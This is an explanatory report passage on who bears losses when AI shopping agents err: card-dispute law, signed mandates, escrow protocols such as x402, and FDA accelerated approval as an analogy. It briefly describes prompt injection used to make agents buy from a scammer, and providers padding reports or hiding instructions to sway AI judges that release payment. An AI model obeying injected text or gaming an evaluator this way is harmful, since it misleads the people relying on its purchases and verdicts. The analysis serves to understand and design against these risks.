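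Regulation Z also lets her raise against the bank most claims she has against the merchant. She must first try to settle with the merchant, and the purchase must exceed $50 and take place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address. State law decides where an online purchase took place. The right covers only what she still owes on the ticket, so it ends once she pays the bill. These conditions don't matter much here, because she must first have a claim against the airline.

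A chargeback moves money between the cardholder's bank and the merchant's bank, which makes sense if the merchant or a thief is at fault. When an AI agent makes the mistake, the company that supplies the agent is usually neither the cardholder's bank nor the merchant. TinyFish, an AI company, describes such a case in its newsletter. An agent books the wrong flight within its spending limit, and "both ends of the transaction look right". The shopper therefore bears the loss unless somebody else agrees to take it.

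Regulation E at first looks more favourable to the shopper. Its test for an unauthorised transfer, as published in the eCFR, the official online edition of federal regulations, requires only that the person who initiated the transfer lacked *actual* authority and that the consumer got no benefit. Benton adds that the bank must prove authorisation. The shopper said "refundable", so she can argue that the agent had no actual authority to buy this ticket.

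However, the definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom she gave the "access device", unless she has told the bank to stop accepting them. The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines an access device as a "card, code, or other means of access" to an account, which probably includes card details saved with an agent. It also limits "person" to human beings and organisations, so she again has to say either that she made the payment herself or that she gave someone the means to make it.

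| | Credit card (Regulation Z) | Debit card (Regulation E) |
|---|---|---|
| Authority that defeats a claim of unauthorised use | Actual, implied or apparent | Actual, or her having supplied the card or code |
| Merchant sends the wrong thing | Covered | Generally not covered |
| Her deadline | 60 days from the statement, in writing | 60 days from the statement, orally or in writing |
| Bank's deadline | Two full billing cycles, at most 90 days | 10 business days, or 45 to 90 days with provisional credit |
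| The $290 ticket | Probably her loss | Probably her loss |

Her case would be stronger if somebody had tricked the agent. The CFPB's comments on credit cards treat a transaction as unauthorised if a person initiated it "through fraud or robbery". A scammer who uses prompt injection to make agents buy from him has arguably done that. The bank could reply that the agent initiated the payment and the scammer only influenced it. She may also find it hard to prove that the agent was tricked, since a manipulated purchase and a careless one look identical on a card statement.

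### What a signed mandate can prove

In the ticket case, the bank can't see what the shopper asked for. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, an open standard announced in 2025, is meant to provide a record of that request. It uses mandates, cryptographically signed statements of what a user has authorised an agent to buy and within what limits. In its first version, one kind of mandate records the shopper's approval of a particular basket, and another records instructions she gives in advance so that the agent can buy while she is away.

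A valid signature is good evidence that somebody who controlled her signing key approved this exact text, and that nobody has changed it since. If the text reads "Denver, August, refundable, under $300", the bank can compare it with the ticket and see that the agent got it wrong. The bank also needs the fare conditions to make that comparison, because an ordinary card record shows little more than the airline's name and the $290 charge.

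But if the agent drafted the mandate from her message and left out "refundable", she may well have signed it on her phone without noticing. The purchase then matches the mandate, and her signature is the airline's best evidence against her. A mandate makes it easier to detect mistakes the agent makes after she signs, but it can hide the ones it made before.

A signed mandate can also be ambiguous. Suppose a buyer asks for a "flexible" ticket, meaning one she can cancel for cash, but the airline uses "flexible" for fares it refunds in vouchers. The mandate is genuine and the ticket complies with it, but she hasn't got what she wanted. Asking her to fill in specific conditions, such as "refund to the original card: yes or no", would help. But the agent would have to know which conditions matter to her, and filling in a form with thirty of them is about as much work as buying the ticket.

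A clear mandate could change who bears the loss even without a new liability rule, because it can weaken the merchant's argument that the agent had apparent authority. If an airline received a signed instruction to buy only refundable tickets but sold the agent a non-refundable one, it would struggle to show that it reasonably believed the agent had permission. This helps shoppers, but it gives merchants a reason to prefer not to see the mandate.

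For now, many shoppers can still catch the mistake before they pay. Nilson Report's *Amex to Protect Cardholders Against AI Agent Errors* notes that agents don't yet act fully autonomously, because the cardholder still approves the payment. She can refuse if she reads the fare conditions at that point, but if she approves without reading them, she has arguably authorised the non-refundable ticket herself, which weakens her case further.

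### Who has offered to pay

In the clearest offer of 2026, American Express announced protection for cardholders against shopping agents' mistakes on 14 April, along with tools for the agents' developers (Fortune, 2026). Fortune described the use of such agents as still relatively limited, so the promise probably cost American Express little at the time.

*The next generation of commerce* sets out the terms of American Express' protection for purchases made by AI agents. It covers US credit cards that the company issues itself. The agent must be registered with American Express and must have sent it the cardholder's authenticated "purchase intent", which is roughly a mandate. If the purchase deviates from that intent, the cardholder first tries to return it, if possible. American Express then covers the full price and other reasonable charges that result directly from the mistake.

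The $290 ticket should qualify, because anyone can check whether a ticket is refundable and costs less than $300. A request for the "best" ticket might not, since the company may reject claims where the intent is "subjective or non-verifiable". The exclusion is understandable, since otherwise every disappointed traveller could claim. But people often delegate because they want someone else to judge what is best, and the exclusion would leave them to pay for those purchases themselves.

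The protection is also still only a promise, with full terms to follow, and American Express can change it at any time. In April the company was still developing the specifications for registering agents and sharing basket details. It is well placed to offer this protection because it runs its own network and issues many of the cards on it. The published terms do not specify whether it will absorb the losses or recover them from the companies that supply the agents.

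Visa's approach so far has focused more on records. It released a framework for agentic payments on 18 April, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). TinyFish says that Visa's rules require "cardholder-defined payment instructions" and the retention of order confirmations for 120 days. It points out that these records show what the system processed, but a dispute over the wrong flight also needs evidence of how the agent interpreted the request and why it chose that flight.

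TinyFish's *Market Pulse* says that systems for letting agents buy things are arriving faster than systems for disputing those purchases. It notes that today's chargeback process depends only on whether the cardholder authorised the transaction. That question has no good answer when a shopper authorised an agent to buy a ticket, but not the one it bought.

On 25 November, Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, announced that it was giving merchants more evidence to use against chargebacks on agents' orders, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026). This should help a merchant who delivered exactly what the agent ordered. It may help the shopper much less, because an order record can show that the agent chose a non-refundable fare without showing that she had asked for a refundable one.

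### The banks' debate

Banks, too, may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). The article covered a discussion in November at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company that large banks own. An enforcement attorney from New York argued there that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

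There is a good case for making the agent's provider cover the loss. The provider can test the agent, see the same mistake across thousands of customers and fix it, which neither the shopper nor the merchant can do. It could also spread the cost over everyone who uses the agent. But it would have to pay for mistakes caused by vague instructions, so it might stop the agent from buying anything complicated. Somebody who runs an open-weight model on her own computer may have no provider to claim against.

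Citi, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase have moved in the opposite direction by limiting what agents can do with customers' bank accounts, Albu (2026) reported in October in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. Bank of America wanted a human to approve money leaving an account and said its limits would stay while it worked out who was liable for payments that AI authorised. The banks have another motive, since agents could move idle deposits to accounts elsewhere that pay more interest.

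Some banks have also changed their terms to put the risk on customers. Under Citi's new online terms, everything an outside agent does with access to an account counts as the customer's own act, even if someone hacks the agent, according to the Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026). PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) covered the same change.

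Such terms probably can't do all they appear to. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, explains that a bank can't use an account agreement to make a consumer bear more of the cost of an unauthorised transfer than Regulation E allows. Nor can it increase her liability because she was careless, even if she wrote her PIN on the card. A consumer has not given access to a hacker who takes over her agent. Citi's terms might therefore be enforceable when an agent misunderstands her, but not when a thief controls it.

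PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were examining banks' liability policies for AI agents, including whether those policies were unfair. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect litigation over how far existing consumer protection law reaches.

### False claims, and honest ones that look false

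Merchants already complain of "friendly fraud", in which a cardholder disputes a charge she authorized. AI agents give cardholders a new excuse for doing this. A traveller whose plans change can claim that she told her agent to buy a refundable ticket, and nobody can disprove it unless somebody kept a record of her instructions.

Honest claims can look much like dishonest ones, because a shopper may discover the mistake only when she tries to cancel. If the woman's trip falls through in late July, she learns then that her ticket is non-refundable. Her 60 days to report a billing error ended on 4 June, and an airline that kept the order confirmation for only 120 days could have deleted it on 8 July. If the trip goes ahead, she may never notice the mistake. The airline therefore hears mostly from people who no longer want to fly, as it would if they were all lying.

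The usual checks don't help much. Regulation Z requires the bank to investigate reasonably before it rejects a claim. The CFPB suggests comparing the charge with her earlier purchases, checking where the goods went and asking what she knows about the person who used the card. These are good ways to detect a stranger, but in the ticket case they would all confirm that the purchase was hers and wouldn't show whether she wanted a refundable fare.

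An agent's involvement may make even fraud by strangers harder to detect. Chargebacks911, another seller of dispute services, argues that agents shop in a consistent, methodical way, which blurs the behavioural signals merchants use to tell good transactions from bad ones. According to The Paypers, the company advises recording what the customer authorised when she delegates, instead of reconstructing it after a dispute. The company has an obvious interest in making the problem sound urgent, but the advice is sensible.

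### Automating both sides

Software is also taking over the paperwork of disputes. Visa has been piloting a tool that uses generative AI to write merchants' responses and predicts which cases they will win, and it plans a wider pilot for late 2026. Another tool shows transaction details early, so that a cardholder who doesn't recognise a legitimate charge may never dispute it. Quartz describes two tools for banks, a predictive model that helps staff with individual decisions and a program that reads documents and fills in forms.

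A shopper's agent could also read every card statement, catch the missing suitcase on 5 April and send the billing error notice the same day, which would help people who never get round to it. But it could also send a notice about anything that might conceivably be wrong. Regulation Z requires the notice to come "from a consumer", and it is unclear whether one that a consumer's agent wrote and sent without her reading it would count.

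Claims that are easy to file are a problem because banks have to spend money investigating them. If a reviewer costs the bank $40 an hour and spends 15 minutes on a case, each case costs $10. That is reasonable for a $290 ticket but not for a $12 phone case. Regulation Z allows the bank to correct an alleged error without investigating, so it would often make sense to refund the $12. But an agent that disputed every small purchase would then win most of the time. The bank may not close an account solely because a customer uses her rights in good faith, so it would have to show that she wasn't acting in good faith before closing her account for these disputes.

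An industry as large as card payments could plausibly still have people judge these disputes one at a time. Chargeflow, citing a Visa earnings release, puts the number of transactions at 281.3 billion in the year to September 2026. If agents made 1 per cent of them, and one in a thousand of those led to a dispute about what the shopper had meant, there would be about 2.8 million such disputes a year. At 15 minutes each, about 390 full-time reviewers could handle them.

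If agents made 10 per cent of the transactions and one in a hundred of those went wrong, there would be 281 million disputes, and reviewing them would take about 39,000 people. These rates are invented, but they aren't far-fetched if agents buy routinely and shoppers' own software files the complaints. Banks would then have to let software decide most cases. That could work for a dispute over whether a ticket was refundable, if the mandate and the fare conditions were both on file. It would work badly for a dispute over whether a ticket counted as "flexible".

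Many of these disputes would also have the same cause. If an update to a popular agent made it confuse vouchers with refunds on one airline's site, 5,000 travellers might each file a claim, and their banks would have to ask separately whether each customer had authorised the charge. One engineer with the agent's logs could answer that question for all of them in an afternoon. Neither Regulation Z nor the ordinary chargeback process provides for a shared answer, since both deal with one cardholder's transactions at a time. A network that registers agents could at least detect the jump in claims and block the faulty agent. American Express has reserved the power to suspend or limit agents' purchases at any time.

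## Escrow: from held deposits to programs that pay on delivery

In escrow, a third party or a program holds the buyer's money until the seller meets agreed conditions. If the seller never delivers, the money is still in escrow, whereas a chargeback has to take it back from a merchant who has already been paid.

### An espresso machine in escrow

Suppose a café owner buys a used espresso machine for $2,000 from a stranger on an online marketplace. She pays the marketplace, which tells the seller that it has the money, and he ships the machine. Once the courier records delivery, she has three days to complain, and if she doesn't, the marketplace pays him. If she complains, it keeps the money while it compares her photographs with his listing and decides who gets it. In American house sales, an escrow company often holds the buyer's deposit in a similar way while she has the house inspected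 and somebody checks that the seller owns it.

Escrow works very well against people who take the money and disappear. Mr Caldwell would have kept his Jaguar if somebody had held it until Norris's cheque cleared.

Now suppose the café owner's AI agent chose the machine. It needs a three-phase electricity supply, as stated in the listing, but her café doesn't have one. The machine arrives on time and works as described, so the marketplace pays the seller. It only had to check that he delivered what the agent ordered. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026), a proposal for judging whether agents did what people asked of them, describes how a user can lose out in this way. Even when the payment is in order and the merchant is honest, her agent may have requested the wrong thing.

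Escrow might still help her by accident. If she notices before the seller ships, he has lost very little and the money is still in escrow, so he may agree to cancel. But she needs his agreement or a marketplace rule that lets her cancel, and she has only until he performs. A seller who has to pack a heavy machine might take a week, whereas a hotel's computer can confirm a room in seconds.

### Final in about a second

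Many of the payments that AI agents make have no holding period. A prominent system for such payments is x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase developed and then handed to a foundation in April 2026. According to Coinbase's *x402 Foundation*, forty organisations joined at launch, including Visa, Mastercard and American Express. x402 payments are mostly in USDC, a stablecoin (a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar).

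Say an agent wants a weather forecast that costs one cent. It requests the page, and the server replies with HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. The agent signs a payment for that amount and repeats the request. A company acting as a facilitator checks the signature and submits the transfer to a blockchain, and the server sends the forecast. Coinbase's *FAQ* gives a settlement time of about one second and describes payments under the two main schemes as "irreversible once executed". A refund is a new transfer that the seller must choose to send. MPP's *Refunds* describes much the same arrangement in another protocol for machine payments.

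A one-cent forecast doesn't need a dispute procedure. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) counted 136.7 million x402 settlements worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. Payments averaged less than half a cent through one facilitator, Heurist, and about $26 through another, Meridian. But an agent stuck in a loop could buy the same one-cent forecast 100,000 times overnight, spending $1,000 in payments that its principal can't reverse. A spending cap would help the principal much more than an undo right.

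x402's *Batch Settlement* describes one x402 scheme that uses the word "escrow". The buyer deposits money once and then signs a voucher for each request, and the seller cashes in the vouchers later. This saves on transaction fees and assures the seller that the money exists, but the seller doesn't have to prove that it delivered anything useful.

### Who may move the money

Shops and hotels need something closer to a card payment, where the merchant reserves the money first and collects it later. Coinbase and Shopify launched the Commerce Payments Protocol in June 2025 to do this with stablecoins. Fortune (2025) reported that Shopify would start with a small group of users and eventually offer stablecoin payments to every merchant on its platform.

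The buyer's money goes into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that moves funds according to fixed rules. Another party, the operator, sends the program its instructions. Base, the blockchain on which the protocol launched, lists six operations:

| Operation | Where the money goes | Who controls it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorise | Buyer to escrow | Operator, with the buyer's signature | Before the buyer's approval expires |
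| Capture | Escrow to merchant | Operator | Before the authorisation expires |
| Charge | Buyer to merchant, in one step | Operator, with the buyer's signature | Before the buyer's approval expires |
| Void | Escrow to buyer | Operator | Any time, for money not yet captured |
| Reclaim | Escrow to buyer | Buyer | Only after the authorisation expires |
| Refund | Back to the buyer after capture | Operator | Before the refund period expires |

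Reclaiming the payment is the only step the buyer controls, and she can't do it until the merchant's time to collect has run out. If her agent ordered the wrong thing a minute ago, she has to ask the operator to void the payment, and the protocol doesn't require the operator to agree.

The program does protect her from theft. She signs a digital fingerprint of the payment terms, including the merchant, the maximum amount and the deadlines, so the operator can't change any of them. According to Base's *Security*, the worst a rogue operator can do is delay a payment, void it too early or take the highest fee she agreed to. But the program can't check whether the merchant has shipped the parcel, so an operator can pay the merchant immediately after reserving the money.

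Much depends on who the operator is. Base allows anyone to be one, including the merchant or the buyer. If the merchant is the operator, the buyer mostly relies on the merchant's word that it won't collect before it delivers. If the buyer is the operator, she can void the payment at any time, so a sensible merchant wouldn't ship until it had been able to collect. Only a neutral operator resembles the marketplace in the espresso machine example.

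AI agents can now use this kind of escrow too. On 13 May 2026, the maintainers of x402 accepted a specification for it that builds on the same contracts (*Add authCapture scheme specification*, A1igator, 2026).

### Three deadlines for one hotel room

*Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) proposes a way to coordinate the escrow program's clock with that of the hotel's reservation system. The design has no measured results, and its authors work for XDC AI, the vendor that would be the operator in the first deployment.

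Suppose an agent asks for a $300 room at 14:30, and the hotel holds one until 15:00. If nobody coordinates the two holds, either can expire first, and either order causes problems.

If the escrow holds the money until 16:00, the hotel releases the room at 15:00 and sells it to somebody else. The buyer has no room, and she can't use her $300 to book another one until 16:00 unless the operator voids the payment.

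If the escrow holds the money only until 14:45, the hotel can go unpaid instead. The agent finds a cheaper room and reclaims the $300 at 14:46. At 14:50 the hotel's system, which still shows a valid reservation, confirms the room and tries to collect the money, but the escrow no longer holds it.

The protocol adds a third deadline, before the other two, after which nobody may confirm the room:

| Time | Event |
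|---|---|
| 14:30 | The hotel holds the room until 15:00, and the agent receives a signed offer |
| 14:32 | The agent signs, and $300 moves into escrow |
| 14:53 | Last moment to confirm the room |
| 14:58 | Any payment for a confirmed room should be final by now |
| 14:59 | The buyer may reclaim the money |
| 15:00 | The hotel's hold ends |

The rule is *c* + *S* < *m* ≤ *r* − *d*, where *c* is the confirmation deadline, *m* the money's expiry, *r* the room's expiry, *S* the safety margin and *d* the largest expected disagreement between clocks. The proposed settings allow 60 seconds for the operator to send its instruction, 120 for the blockchain to include it, 30 for clock differences and some time for the transaction to become final, which together come to less than five minutes. The rule holds here even with a safety margin of five minutes, because a confirmation deadline of 14:53 plus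 five minutes is 14:58, the money expires at 14:59, and that is more than 30 seconds before the room expires at 15:00.

If the hotel's system isn't ready to confirm until 14:55, the software connecting it to the protocol blocks the confirmation. The escrow program would also reject a confirmation dated after 14:53. If nobody confirms, the buyer gets her money back at 14:59, and the room stays on hold for another minute with no money in escrow. The same order of expiry cost the hotel $300 before, but it is harmless now because nobody can sell the room during that minute.

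The margin can still fail. If the hotel confirms at 14:52 and the operator's connection then goes down for ten minutes, the buyer can end up with both the room and the $300. Mohammadkhani and colleagues make the operator pay the hotel in that case. That seems fair, since the operator chose the margin and runs the connection. However, the hotel now depends on the operator staying solvent.

None of this would have helped the manager whose assistant booked the airport hotel. The hotel might confirm at 14:33 and the operator collect at 14:35, but she wouldn't read the email until the next morning. The protocol keeps refunds possible for at least 30 days by default, but only up to the amount the hotel's cancellation rules allow, which is nothing for a non-refundable room.

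### 668 payments to one contract

It is hard to tell how much agents use escrow. The best evidence so far comes from *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating AI agents on a blockchain. It covers every registration and rating on three blockchains from launch in early 2026 to 13 May, with 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings. Most registrations were placeholders, and only 3 to 15 per cent, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

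An agent in this system can receive an x402 payment directly or through escrow. With escrow, the client opens a job that names a provider, an expiry date and, optionally, an evaluator to check the work. The client's money goes into a shared contract, which pays the provider, minus fees, if the job succeeds and refunds the client if it fails or expires.

On Base, 669 ratings referred to an x402 payment. In 668 of them, the money had gone to the same escrow contract, which belongs to the Agent Commerce Protocol platform.

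The study doesn't measure what share of all agent payments goes through escrow, so we can't conclude that nearly all of them do. Those 669 ratings are about half a per cent of the 122,798 on Base, and this platform's users may be more likely to attach a payment reference. The concentration arises because every job on the platform uses the same contract.

Still, a serious bug in that contract could affect every job on the platform at once. The Commerce Payments Protocol keeps each operator's funds in a separate vault to limit such damage. Payments are also hard to trace because a deposit into the shared contract carries no job number. A principal whose agent has paid $400 into the contract can't tell from that transaction which provider the money was for.

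### Who says the seller delivered?

The program needs confirmation that the seller has met the condition, and Mohammadkhani and colleagues vary the source of that confirmation by type of purchase. If the agent is buying a digital token, the program can check directly that the token has arrived. For travel and shipped goods, the operator's software signs a receipt stating that the seller's system has reported a booking or a shipment, and the buyer has perhaps 24 hours to challenge it. For a plumber's visit, the seller's own statement is enough, and the buyer has perhaps 72 hours to challenge it. For freelance work, the money stays in escrow until the buyer accepts the work or an arbiter rules on it.

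The hotel receipt proves only that the operator's software made a statement at a particular time. As the paper acknowledges, it doesn't prove that the seller did anything. The buyer can phone the hotel to check within the 24-hour challenge window. But if her agent books in August for a stay in December, that window closes months before she can find out whether the hotel has a room for her. A complaint that the agent chose the wrong hotel would fail however long she had to make it, because the receipt is accurate.

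Escrow comes closest to covering the agent's own mistakes when the agent hires a freelancer. If an agent commissions a logo with the wrong company name on it, the principal can inspect it and refuse to release the money. But if the designer followed the agent's instructions, a fair arbiter should pay him anyway.

### When the certifier is also an AI

People can't inspect thousands of small jobs an hour, so the evaluators will often be AI models too. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan list the known weaknesses of language models as judges: the models tend to prefer longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own output, and carefully chosen wording can mislead them. These weaknesses do more harm when the judge's verdict releases money, because the provider then has a reason to exploit them. The provider could, for example, pad its report or hide instructions in it.

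Sharing a model makes this worse. An evaluator that runs on the same model as the provider may favour the provider's work, and one that runs on the same model as the buyer's agent may misread the request in the same way. For example, if the agent and the evaluator both think a "flexible" ticket is one the airline refunds in vouchers, the agent will buy that ticket and the evaluator will approve it.

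ERC-8004 ratings would be no use to a buyer choosing an evaluator. Xiong and colleagues found that a single extra top rating could lift the median agent's average to 90 out of 100, and that submitting a rating on Base cost about a quarter of a cent. They also flagged 90.6 per cent of reviewers on Base as probably coordinated, because their accounts shared a source of funds.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) instead proposes an insurance scheme that decides claims without relying on judgement. When a user files a claim, the agent's provider has three days to send a signed record of what the agent did. If it sends nothing, the user wins. Otherwise, a verifier compares the record with digital fingerprints held in escrow, so that the provider can't alter it undetected, and then runs a fixed test from a catalogue.

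A padded report won't sway a fixed test, but somebody has to write the test beforehand. A test could easily check that a ticket is refundable. It could also have checked that the machine runs on the café's electricity supply if someone had thought of that requirement, but then the agent would probably have ordered the right machine.

### Provisional settlement in RAILS

RAILS, a proposal from the Toronto company Evolutionairy AI, combines fixed tests with judgement. Before the work starts, the parties turn the request into a signed, machine-readable contract with criteria for success and a minimum standard of evidence. Afterwards, several verifiers assess the result. They might include a program that checks receipts, an AI judge and a human arbiter. Each declares the evidence it relied on, and verdicts based on weaker evidence count for less.

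The resulting payment instruction stays provisional until the evidence meets the minimum standard, the verifiers' combined confidence is high enough, any conflict between them is over, and the time for appeals has run out. In the Commerce Payments Protocol, by contrast, a captured payment becomes final once the refund deadline passes, even if nobody has checked it. Requiring a check as well as a deadline is an improvement, because payments are more likely to go unchecked when AI agents are involved.

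Verifiers check only the criteria in the contract, though. If the café owner's agent drafts a contract that doesn't mention electricity, every verifier can correctly report that the machine meets the criteria. RAILS mainly guarantees that no significant payment is made on evidence below the agreed standard. That is useful, but it won't get her $2,000 back if the contract left out a requirement she needed.

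Provisional status also needs a payment system that can reverse a payment or hold it back. With an ordinary x402 payment, the seller has the money within a second, even if the payment is provisional under RAILS. Taking the money back would also be unfair to an honest seller who delivered what the agent ordered. RAILS assigns fault, so in principle the agent's provider could pay instead, but only if it has set money aside.

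### What locked money costs

Setting money aside is expensive, and sometimes both sides have to do it. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes a scheme in which the client locks up the fee before the work starts and the provider posts collateral.

Suppose a hotel takes $100,000 a month in bookings from agents, and an operator holds each payment for 30 days so that principals have time to notice mistakes. The hotel is then always waiting for about $100,000. If it borrows that amount at 10 per cent, it pays $10,000 a year in interest, or roughly $2.50 for each $300 booking, whether or not the booking was a mistake. Some businesses couldn't wait that long at all. Base, which promotes fast payment, says that for a business short of cash, the difference between money now and money next week "can be existential".

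Agents can also tie up rooms and credit without buying anything. In the Agentic Settlement Protocol, the hotel holds a room before the agent sees the final offer, so an agent that compares 20 hotels takes 20 rooms off the market to book one. If 1,000 people send such agents to find rooms for the same conference, hotels could place 20,000 holds for 1,000 guests. Offers expire quickly, which limits the damage, but an agent can request new ones.

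The protocol also limits how much refundable business each seller can have outstanding, since the operator may have to cover the refunds. Mohammadkhani and colleagues give the example of a seller that has used $90,000 of a $100,000 limit. If a hundred agents request $1,000 quotes at once and the operator checks each one separately, it could approve them all and be exposed to $190,000. The operator therefore counts each quote against the limit when it issues the quote. However, ten agents that are only browsing can then block the seller's real customers until those ten quotes expire.

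The insurance scheme pays the oldest claims first, and only while its reserve can cover them. If a faulty update made thousands of agents fail at once, many of their users would have to wait for their money.

Transaction fees alone can make escrow too expensive for very small payments. *AGNT2* (2026) measured an escrow contract for jobs that involve several agents, and estimated a cost of 33 cents for ten agents on a cheap blockchain. Its formula implies about ten cents for a single agent, nearly a third of the average x402 payment and about ten times the price of the one-cent forecast. A simpler contract might cost less, since Base advertises typical fees of under a cent per transaction. But even a half-cent fee would add 50 per cent to the price of the forecast, so agents will probably keep making payments of that size with no way to undo them.

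## Provisional approval: early drug approvals and signatures awaiting ratification

Approvals can be provisional, just as payments in escrow are, and much then depends on what happens if nobody takes further action. American regulators approve some drugs early, and those approvals stand until someone withdraws them. But a minister's signature on a treaty usually doesn't bind her country until the country ratifies it.

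### Approving a drug before the proof is in

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordinarily wants evidence that a drug helps patients feel better, function better or live longer. For a slow disease, that evidence can take many years to collect, so since 1992 the agency has offered accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious conditions. It accepts a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, such as whether a cancer has stopped growing. The company can then sell the drug but must run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients actually benefit.

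If that trial fails, the FDA may withdraw the approval but doesn't have to. Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*, describes the procedure that applied until the end of 2022. The agency's drug centre first proposed withdrawal. The company then had 15 days to request a hearing and another 30 to submit its data. Outside experts attended the hearing and voted, and then the agency's leaders decided. The regulations call this procedure "expedited", but the drug could stay on sale throughout.

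### Makena, 2011 to 2023

Makena was a weekly hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already given birth prematurely. The FDA's drug centre set out the evidence in 2022, when it argued for withdrawing the drug.

| | Original trial, 1999–2002 | Confirmatory trial, 2009–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Women enrolled | 463 | 1,708 |
| Births before 37 weeks, Makena vs placebo | 37% vs 55% | 23% vs 22% |
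| Births before 35 weeks | 21% vs 31% | 11% vs 12% |
| Babies who died or had a serious complication | 11.9% vs 17.2%, not statistically significant | 5.4% vs 5.2% |

The original trial looked impressive, but its placebo group did unusually badly. The researchers had expected 37 per cent of those women to give birth early, which turned out to be the rate among the women on Makena. The trial also wasn't designed to show whether the babies were healthier. In 2006 the FDA's outside advisers voted 16 to 5 that births before 37 weeks were not an adequate surrogate for the babies' health. Later research found that babies born only a few weeks early also do worse than full-term ones, and in February 2011 the FDA granted Makena accelerated approval.

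The approval made the confirmatory trial harder to run. Few American women wanted to risk a placebo when their doctor could prescribe the drug, so the researchers recruited mostly abroad, and 61 per cent of the women came from Russia and Ukraine. The trial did not confirm that the drug worked. Covis, which later acquired Makena, argued that the trial had enrolled women at lower risk than the original one had. The drug centre replied that higher-risk women hadn't responded any better in either trial.

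AMAG Pharmaceuticals, which owned Makena before Covis, announced the failure in March 2019. The drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, and AMAG requested a hearing nine days later. The FDA took ten months to grant the hearing and another fourteen to hold it. In October 2022 the outside experts voted 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on the market during another trial.

Covis then agreed to withdraw Makena but asked for a 21-week wind-down, according to Citeline's *End Of An Accelerated Approval Odyssey*. A full course of injections takes about that long. In April 2023 the FDA ended the approval with immediate effect, but acknowledged that some of the drug had already gone out to pharmacies and clinics.

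Makena stayed on the market for twelve years, four of them after its confirmatory trial failed. The Center for Evidence-based Policy's *Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate (Makena) for Reducing the Risk of Preterm Birth* (2025) estimates that Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, spent $362.3 million on Makena and its generic versions from 2019 to 2021, for at least 66,000 women. Citeline's *Makena's Reimbursement Coverage Remained Unchanged After Confirmatory Trial Failure* reported that private insurers also kept paying without restrictions. Withdrawal stopped future sales but couldn't undo the injections already given, up to 20 per pregnancy, or the risk of blood clots that came with them.

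### How the other early approvals turned out

Makena is an extreme case. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* followed 167 cancer uses that the FDA approved early between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 of them (61 per cent) to full approval, after a median of 3.10 years. Another 31 (19 per cent) had been withdrawn, after a median of 3.83 years, and 34 were still pending. In a separate sample, *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of 67 American cancer drugs awaiting confirmation had missed their confirmation deadline.

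Most companies withdraw a failed drug when the FDA asks. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, count only three that have contested a proposed withdrawal. Removal took 11 months for the breast cancer use of Avastin, 30 months for Makena and seven months for Pepaxto, a multiple myeloma treatment.

Pepaxto was the only one of the three to fall under a reform that Congress passed in December 2022. The reform gave the FDA a faster withdrawal procedure and let it require the confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, which should prevent the recruitment problem that Makena had. Companies must also report progress every 180 days instead of once a year. The reform didn't apply to Makena because the FDA had already published its proposal to withdraw the drug. The FDA still grants exemptions. In September 2025 it approved Forzinity,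 for a syndrome with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States, and gave the company until early 2026 to start enrolling patients in the confirmatory trial.

### The case for approving early anyway

Refusing early approval is also irreversible for some patients, because they die before the confirmatory trial is finished. A fair assessment of Makena's twelve years on the market has to count the patients whom other early approvals helped.

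*The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs gained about 911,000 American patients 263,000 years of life, with a range of 148,000 to 368,000. This estimate calls for some caution because Johnson & Johnson, which sells cancer drugs, uses it to answer the programme's critics in *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology*. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* looked at 178,708 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, and found a smaller gain of about 76,000 years, at an extra cost of $20.1 billion. Three of the 90 drug uses accounted for more than two-thirds of the gain.

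Of the 167 cancer uses, 133 had reached an outcome, and 77 per cent of those succeeded while 23 per cent failed. As a crude estimate, the average early approval therefore gave patients 0.77 × 3.10 = 2.4 years of earlier access to a drug that worked and 0.23 × 3.83 = 0.9 years of access to one that didn't. Early approval does more good than harm unless the harm from a year of selling a failed drug is more than about 2.7 times the benefit from a year of selling a good one. Halving the time to withdrawal would double that threshold without making anybody wait longer.

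This calculation uses medians where it should use means, and it ignores the pending drugs. It also assumes that full approval proves a drug works, which is too generous. Still, drug regulators have reason to find the case for early approval fairly strong, because most early approvals work out and the ones that fail usually end within a few years.

### Signing a treaty without being bound by it

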